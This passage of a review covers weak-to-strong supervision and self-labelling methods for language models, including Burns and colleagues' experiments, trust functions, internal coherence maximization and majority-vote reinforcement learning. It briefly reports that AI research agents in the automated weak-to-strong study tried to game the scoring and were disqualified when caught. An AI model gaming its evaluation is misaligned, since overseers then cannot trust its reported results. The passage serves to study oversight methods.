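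where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the student's answer. This amounts to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat p$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" 80% and the student gives it 30%, which rounds to "no". Plain fine-tuning pulls the student up towards 80%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the blended label is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, so the student moves further towards "no".

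Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. The weak labels therefore dominate at first, while the student is learning what the task is. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, after about 13% of training, the blended label always favors the student's own answer, even if the supervisor gives the opposite answer a probability of 1. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on the blended labels raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

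The loss reinforces any confident answer, right or wrong, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain fine-tuning. Using it also requires knowing the share of "yes" answers, as with several of the losses for partial labels. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to make half of each batch count as "yes". The method is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes most of what a chatbot writes.

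### The case for elicitation

Burns and colleagues argue that a student model can do better than the weak labels it is trained on because it doesn't have to learn the task from them. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate that the trainer wants the model to use this representation, out of everything it has learned. Wrong labels do little harm as long as the labels as a whole fit the intended task better than any other task the model could easily do.

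Some of their measurements support this. Larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. The researchers also used trusted labels to train linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On a set of language tasks, such a probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. A model fully fine-tuned on trusted labels was right 82% of the time. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

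Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and humans supervising a stronger model, and both could make the results too optimistic. One is that a future model may be able to imitate its supervisors' errors more easily. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people will write, including their mistakes, but the students in the experiment had no such pretraining on a small model's mistakes. A model trained on weak labels could learn either "give the right answer" or "give the answer a labeller would give", much as an agent in CoinRun could learn either "reach the coin" or "go right". The imitation rule fits the weak labels better because it also accounts for the wrong ones.

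The other difference is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers. A student that learns from a weak model to answer simple science questions was probably pretrained on similar questions and answers from web forums. Answers beyond human ability may not appear in any text, and an ability with no examples in the pretraining data could be harder to bring out.

An experiment with images addresses part of this concern. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs for a student model that had learned only from unlabelled images, so no category labels could have leaked into the student's pretraining. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. However, people can sort photographs well, so the experiment leaves open what would happen with superhuman abilities.

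Bowkis and colleagues suggest that people might instead label only the cases they can judge and hope the model's skill carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using correct labels. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

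### Which mistakes a student inherits

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly also learns every mistake in them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero. Plain fine-tuning on unlimited data would produce this result. A student can beat its supervisor only if something prevents it from fitting the labels completely, such as a short training run or an inability to represent some of the errors.

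Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy rose and then fell during training, as is usual with noisy labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often began to fall before it had finished its first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy on trusted labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end.

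Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple case, in which labels are numbers and the student fits a weighted sum of fixed features. The supervisor's error $e$ splits into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. With enough data, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

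where $A$ is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. It beats its supervisor if what it filters out is larger than $A$.

A less accurate supervisor can train a more accurate model if the supervisor's errors cancel out in training. Suppose two radiologists estimate the volume of bleeds to train a model that receives only the scans. The first overestimates by 3 ml early in every shift and underestimates by 3 ml late in it, for an average squared error of 9. The second overestimates by 2 ml for bleeds near the skull and underestimates by 2 ml for deeper ones, for an average squared error of 4. The first radiologist's errors cancel out because the scans don't show the time of day. A model trained on the second radiologist's estimates learns all of that radiologist's errors, because the scans show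 where each bleed is.

Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends partly on the student. If the student also received the time of each scan, it could learn the shift errors too. A more capable student may be able to learn more of its supervisor's mistakes, which is one reason not to assume that greater ability makes weak supervision safer.

When $A$ is zero, the student's improvement equals its average squared disagreement with its own training labels. Li and Cai trace this result to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024. Measuring the disagreement doesn't require trusted labels, but it is impossible to tell from the weak labels alone whether $A$ is zero. If $A$ is large, the student may be worse than its supervisor.

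The same problem affects the choice between supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same pair of supervisors, each of which gives the same answers in both situations. In one, the best training label is five-eighths of the first supervisor's answer plus three-eighths of the second's, and in the other the weights are reversed. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation is real, but a few trusted labels can. The number needed depends on the number of supervisors and how noisy the labels are, not on the size of the student. These results assume squared error and a simple kind of student, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. It is still unknown how often the most accurate supervisor is the wrong choice for a language model.

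### Why pretraining matters

If weak labels mostly elicit abilities a model already has, they should fail on a model that lacks those abilities. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 copies of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pretraining. They trained each copy to predict which responses were more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a model with about one billion parameters.

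Students copied from the model early in pretraining did worse than their supervisor. For Pythia, this was true of roughly the first 15 copies. Later copies overtook the supervisor, and then their accuracy levelled off. A copy's linear probe accuracy predicted the success of weak supervision better than its pretraining loss did. This fits the idea that weak labels work when the model already represents the relevant distinction in an accessible form.

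Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified model of this process. Let $d$ be the distance between the student's parameters and the right ones. Near the right answer, the data pull the student towards it with a strength of at least $\mu d^2$, while the bias in the weak labels pushes it away with a strength of at most $\phi d$. The pull wins as long as

$$\mu d^2 > \phi d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d > \frac{\phi}{\mu}$$

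Fine-tuning brings the student closer to the right answer until the two forces balance, and after that only labels with less bias help. The inequality holds only in a region around the right answer, so pretraining has to place the student there first. In this theoretical model, a student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing from the same amount of data, even with perfect labels. In simulations, students that kept training long after they outperformed the supervisor slowly drifted back towards its mistakes.

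### Rewriting the labels first

Weak labels are harder to use when the output is free text. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tried to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate using answers from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. After fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", a request it had handled easily before. It said in pirate style that it would help but gave no rhymes.

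In one mathematical model of the problem, plain fine-tuning provably produces a compromise between the weak labels and the original model, and this compromise keeps part of the error of both. If each has a squared error of 1, an even compromise has a squared error of at least 0.5. Training on more of the same labels doesn't remove this error.

To fix this, the researchers have the strong model rewrite the labels. The prompt shows it several of Falcon's answers followed by a new question, and the model copies the style of the examples but uses its own knowledge for the facts. GPT-3.5 answered the question about the film in pirate style this way and correctly named Paul Newman. The researchers then fine-tune the strong model on the rewritten answers.

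The proof that this works assumes that the strong model can already produce the right answer in some style, and that the supervisor only needs to show it which one. These assumptions hold for the pirate and film trivia examples. If the supervisor is also wrong about what makes an answer good, the strong model will learn the wrong standard from the supervisor's examples and apply it competently.

### Knowing which labels to trust

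Another approach is to discard the weak labels that are probably wrong and leave the rest unchanged. A supervisor's stated confidence is a poor guide to which labels are wrong, because models are often confident in their mistakes. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations instead. A trust function is a small neural network that takes as input the activations at the end of the supervisor's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It is trained on a dataset with trusted labels, then used to score the supervisor's answers on a new dataset without them. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

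The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several students. All the training sets for a given student and task were the same size.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Weak labels chosen by trust function | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
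| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In most cases the chosen labels worked nearly as well as trusted ones. For one chess student they worked better, mainly because the trust function chose more useful puzzles. The student scored 43.6% when trained on the chosen puzzles with official answers in place of the supervisor's moves, compared with 39.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with official answers. Training through a chain of students, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one, raised the score to 48.2%.

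The method needs trusted labels, though not for the target task. In one chess experiment, a trust function trained on 1,000 labels ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 did so 96% of the time. The general-knowledge test used about 100,000 labelled exam questions. The labels must also come from a task similar to the target task. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions ranked the right answer higher only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

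Trusted labels from the target task had a role as well. For general knowledge and mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used them to decide how many weak labels to keep, which made the comparison fair but would be impossible without an answer key. They describe a cheaper alternative, which is to check a small sample. If $n$ of the checked answers score above a chosen threshold and a share $\hat r$ of those are wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true share of wrong labels above the threshold is at most

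$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 3% of 400 such answers are wrong, the true share of wrong answers is below about 9% with 95% confidence. This works if somebody can judge the 400 answers reliably. For tasks beyond human ability, the trust function would have to learn from easier tasks and carry over to harder ones. In the mathematics test, a mild version of this, only about 69% of the chosen labels were right, compared with 98% for general knowledge.

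### Nine agents and one score

By 2026, AI agents could work on raising PGR themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used an open Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion in picking the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or 800 hours in total, inventing methods, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the work cost about $18,000.

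One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles the Dawid–Skene procedure for combining annotators. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines the weak label with the student's own leaning. Suppose the untrained student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B, and on examples like this one the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The new probability for A is

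$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

The student trains on that probability instead of the label "B", and the method then uses the trained student to help re-estimate the supervisor's reliability. Another method, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.93, relied heavily on whether the student gave the same verdict when the two responses were swapped, which is close to training without a supervisor.

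The agents' methods transferred unevenly to new datasets. The best had a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics and 0.47 for judging code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method that had a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that others had scored higher, so the best method remains untested at that scale.

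The agents also tried to game the scoring in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

### What PGR can show without an answer key

Computing PGR requires trusted labels to train the ceiling model and to test every model involved, and in these experiments the supervisors usually learned from trusted labels too. Researchers therefore can't compute it on a task without such labels. They can use it to develop methods on tasks where answers are available, in the hope that those methods will also work where they aren't.

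Trusted labels can influence the result of a rehearsal even if no student trains on them. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. The agents could request unlimited scores, so trusted labels determined which of their methods were kept. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between models. The figures for mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, although the researchers adjusted some settings for those datasets too. Someone working on a task without an answer key would have no such score to improve.

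PGR can also overstate how much weak labels help, because it doesn't account for what the student could do before fine-tuning. If the student in the opening example had started at 80% accuracy, the weak labels would have lowered it to 75%, yet its PGR would still be 0.5. Burns and colleagues found such drops in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring improvement from the student's performance before fine-tuning. Random weak labels raised OLMo2-13B from 73.8% to 74.7% on general knowledge, which is 12% of the improvement that trusted labels gave. The PGR for the same result is 0.83, because the supervisor was right only 43.1% of the time.

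A high PGR can also hide systematic errors, as high accuracy did with the small bleeds. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 0.9 points below the ceiling. In the earlier set of 10,000 head scans, that gap is 90 scans, which could all be small bleeds. The student would then miss more than a third of the 250 small bleeds in the set.

A few hundred trusted labels are enough to show whether a student beats its supervisor by a wide margin, so a hospital or company with some expert time could run that test. Measuring the ceiling is harder because it takes a full training set of trusted labels. If no expert can judge the task, neither test is possible, and the only evidence is that the method worked on other tasks with other kinds of error. Burns and colleagues suggest a closer simulation of this case, in which eight- or nine-year-olds label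 data for a strong model. The labels would then contain human mistakes instead of a small model's, but adults would still know the right answers and have written them down, probably somewhere in the model's pretraining data.

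## Can a model label its own training data?

A model can label its own training data if it already has the ability the task requires and its right answers are more consistent with one another than its wrong ones are. Under those conditions, models trained on their own labels have done about as well as models trained on a few thousand trusted labels. If either condition fails, the model becomes more certain of its mistakes, and nothing in the training signal reveals this.

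The experiments with weak supervisors suggest that a model might be able to label its own training data. If labels mostly show a pretrained model which of its existing abilities to use, the supervisor may be unnecessary. The model still needs some signal that favours right answers, and every method below uses a form of consistency, whether between a statement and its negation, between labels, or between repeated answers to the same question.

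### Looking for truth in the activations

A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on this fact, called contrast-consistent search:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out with both answers.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers.
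3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word itself.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of $p_+$ and the "No" text a probability of $p_-$, the loss for that question is

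$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+,\, p_-)^2$$

Neither part of the loss uses labels. The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% every time, so the second part rewards confidence. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, two answers of 50% give 0.25, and answers of 100% and 0% give zero.

The loss is also zero if the probe gets every question backwards, so the probe sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever assignment was more accurate. Choosing that assignment takes at least a few trusted labels, although they also describe a way to identify the true group without any.

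Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on trusted labels. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could therefore still find right answers in the activations when the model's output was wrong.

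### Other things that are consistent

A probe can pass the consistency test without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can pass perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero on every question.

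The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search.

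Real data don't end in "Banana", so another version inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The methods recovered Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted her answer on new texts about companies. Probes trained on trusted labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but something else was more prominent.

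Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. Representing the beliefs found in different political groups, cultures and superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as coherent as the facts. As in the example of the two ministers, several explanations fit the data equally well.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

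$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight, usually 50. To compute the sum, the program puts the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and measures how likely the model then finds each label. The sum is high when all the labels follow one idea that the model has already learned.

Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless follows a single idea, so each label makes the other easier to predict. Labeling honesty and cheating as more harmless isn't contradictory, but the labels don't help to predict each other. If all four claims are labeled "true", the labels might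 be easy to predict, but each claim contradicts its reverse.

The program can't try every possible set of labels, so it starts with about eight random labels and adds to them. It picks an example, gives it the most likely label according to the model, and fixes any contradictions in the way that gives the highest score. The program keeps the new label if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the label with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, it has a 61% chance of keeping a label that lowers the score by 5 at the first step and a 4% chance at the 256th. The program can also revisit old labels, which is probably why the results got only moderately worse when every starting label was wrong.

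Wen and colleagues fine-tuned or prompted Llama base models with these labels and measured accuracy on new examples. The table includes contrast-consistent search for comparison.

| Task | Trusted labels | Crowd labels | Model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
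| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |
| Which of two chat responses is better? | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

On three tasks, the model's own labels came within about one point of trusted ones, and on the fourth they did better than labels from crowd workers. The blog task matters because human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

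The errors in the model's own labels did less harm than random errors. When the researchers randomly flipped correct labels to match the accuracy of the model's labels, the results were clearly worse. Random errors are usually less harmful than non-random ones when a model learns a task from scratch. Here, though, the labels only have to identify a concept the model has already learned, and random flips make that concept harder to identify.

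Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a chat assistant. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and they trained a reward model on those labels. They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A third reward model scored the two assistants equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

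The judge in that comparison was also a model. A direct test of the two reward models was less favourable to model-generated labels. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 5,000 pairs, human labels gave the more accurate reward model on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

The method can't find an arbitrary preference, as a last experiment shows. The researchers decided to prefer whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun.

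### Simpler methods and more data

Much of the gain doesn't require the elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried simpler methods on the same datasets. They put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which shows the model the task's format but nothing about the correct answers. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. For chat responses, a single randomly labelled example came within one point of correctly labelled ones.

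They then added two features of Wen and colleagues' method: feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions. The combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap when they used prompting, and 91% to 99% when they used fine-tuning. They conclude that matching a small number of trusted labels on these datasets "is not a very high bar".

The match also depended on the small number of training examples. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000, accuracy with trusted labels rose by about ten percentage points. The self-labelling methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that self-made labels only draw out abilities the model already has, while training on many trusted labels also adds new ones. Shrivastava and colleagues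 didn't test internal coherence maximization itself at the larger size.

In their attempt to reproduce the original search, the accuracy of the labels for chat responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256. They could detect the fall only by checking against trusted labels, so someone without such labels couldn't have known to stop at 75%.

The result on misconceptions has another weakness, because the consistency rule used the answer key, which wouldn't be available on a new task. The rule required all answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. Once the model labels London as wrong, the rule forces it to label Rome and Moscow as wrong too.

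### Harder data

Standard benchmarks are also unusually easy for label-free methods. They tend to have equal numbers of true and false examples, a clear answer to every question, and no feature that stands out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that lack these properties.

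They included methods based on easy-to-hard generalization, in which only the easy cases have trusted labels, as in the earlier chess experiment. Previous work had found that probes trained on simple statements could also work on harder multiple-choice questions. Here the easy cases were statements that one number is larger than another.

Labels can follow a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth. In one dataset, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a statement that someone agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most lost less than five points when extra punctuation was added and less than two when the tense was changed, presumably because those features are less prominent to the model. In another dataset, the model was asked whether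 political statements were factually correct. All but one kind of method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The exception, a weighted combination of many probes, failed on a similar test with online comments.

**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues made the training data 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one. With 99% or 100% safe data, no method that learned from those data ranked the pair correctly more than 75% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The probe trained only on comparing numbers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 67% with an eight-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, imbalance wasn't always harmful, and some probes did as well or better when every training example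 was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the overall spread in scores came from the mathematics. The share is about 50% if a method is equally confident about both. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at the mathematics. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the method that feeds predictions back into the prompt ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

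Combining label-free and easy-to-hard training sometimes helped, as did combining many probes, but no method worked reliably on any of the three problems. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, and its mix of arithmetic and politics is artificial. Still, a method meant for tasks that people can't check will have to handle most of these problems at once.

### Reward by majority vote

The methods described so far label yes-or-no questions. For problems with a short answer, the label can come from a vote among the model's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using these labels in place of an answer key.

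Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained on them using the majority vote among its own answers instead of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.6% to 10.0%. Models can become much more accurate than their own initial majority vote, because the program takes a new vote as the model improves. But the gains shrink as problems get harder. A small Qwen model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of a mathematics benchmark's five levels and 17 on the hardest.

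It is odd that this works on AIME, since only 37% of the initial majority answers were right. But Zuo and colleagues report that 92% of the rewards were right, because a wrong answer can correctly get a reward of 0 even when the majority answer is also wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 204, and eight attempts give 17 twice, 204 once and five other numbers once each. The vote picks 17, but the five other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are right.

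That figure makes the method look better than it is, however. The only answers with a positive reward are the two 17s. Under DeepSeek's update rule, each gets an advantage of 1.73, while the correct answer and all the others get −0.58, so training on this problem pushes the model towards 17. Yet *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on small datasets can improve reasoning even when the majority answer is wrong, so an update evidently affects more than the answer to one problem.

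Taking more votes doesn't fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the bad luck of a small sample from a model's settled preference for a wrong answer. With two possible answers, $m$ votes and a probability $\rho$ that a single answer is right, the chance that the vote differs from the model's preferred answer is at most

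$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. If single answers are right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time and a majority of 65 about 95%. If single answers are right 40% of the time, those figures are 32% and about 5%. More votes make the label more stable in both cases.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving its majority answer drives the probability of its likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. He et al. similarly conclude that all rewards that come from the model itself, including rewards for sounding confident, sharpen the preferences it started with. In their experiments, accuracy always rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices.

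A model's performance can collapse completely when it trains on its own labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that trained on science problems and was rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a problem about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts agreed, it earned the full reward. Self-training on Odia similarly ended in fluent English.

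Some remedies make it harder for a model to agree with itself on a wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses reworded versions of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of plain majority voting fell sharply. Rewording doesn't help if the model repeats the same misconception however the question is worded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking popular answers with external tools, which can correct a misconception, but only where a tool can check the answer.

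### Gains from random rewards

A higher benchmark score doesn't show that the labels were good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

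On average, a random reward should not change a model's behaviour, since it encourages each answer as often as it discourages it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative increase. A token with a probability of 10% hits the limit at 12%, but one at 90% would hit it only at 108%, which is impossible. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the model does more of what it already tends to do. Qwen's maths models tend to reason in the style of computer code, which suits these problems.

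A rival explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Part of the gain may also come from how it was measured, since Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that scores in several such papers differed from official or standardised ones.

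The effect isn't unique to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised a partly trained OLMo-2 model's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training problems were strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. Removing the instruction changed the result sharply. The model already had the ability, and practice at responding to the instruction was enough to bring out much of it.

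Majority-vote results on Qwen and older mathematics tests are therefore weak evidence that the votes carried information. The gains on Llama are smaller but more convincing, because random rewards did little for the Llama models in Shao and colleagues' setting. Wen and colleagues' experiments are also more convincing, because they used Llama and Claude.

### When agreement tracks truth

When a model answers the same question several times, agreement among its answers is a good guide to correctness if there are many ways to be wrong and the wrong answers have no common cause. Arithmetic slips, for example, produce many different numbers, while correct calculations all produce the same one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that, in practice, the majority answer must be more accurate than a single answer at every round of training. Agreement is a bad guide to anything the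 model learned wrong from its training text, because the model repeats the same error each time.

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of radiology reports in which radiologists missed small bleeds. Given a scan with a small bleed, it outputs "no haemorrhage" all eight times it is run. It labels the opposite statement false with equal confidence, and its labels for similar scans predict one another perfectly. Every measure of agreement is as high as it would be if the labels were right, and training on them raises agreement further. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

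A radiologist could expose the problem by rereading enough scans with small bleeds, but no expert can do the same for some of the tasks where researchers want label-free training. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could assemble a test set of such cases, so a detector's failure could stay hidden until it caused serious damage.

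## What human input remains when the labels are gone?

People still decide what goes into the training data, which trained model to keep, and whether it works well enough to use. Choosing and testing a model usually require trusted labels, and showing that a model rarely fails can take more trusted labels than training it on them would have. Weak supervision has therefore saved much more human work in training than in testing.

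### Choices in unlabelled pictures

Lao (2026) argues in *Position*, a computer vision paper, that choosing how to take photographs and which ones to keep is a form of human supervision. Someone who photographs a tiger usually puts it in the middle of the frame, and someone who builds a dataset of animals keeps the photographs that show the tiger clearly. A model trained on these pictures benefits from both choices, although nobody has labelled anything. Even an unfiltered web search returns very regular pictures. When Lao searched for "cup", many of the handles pointed to the right.

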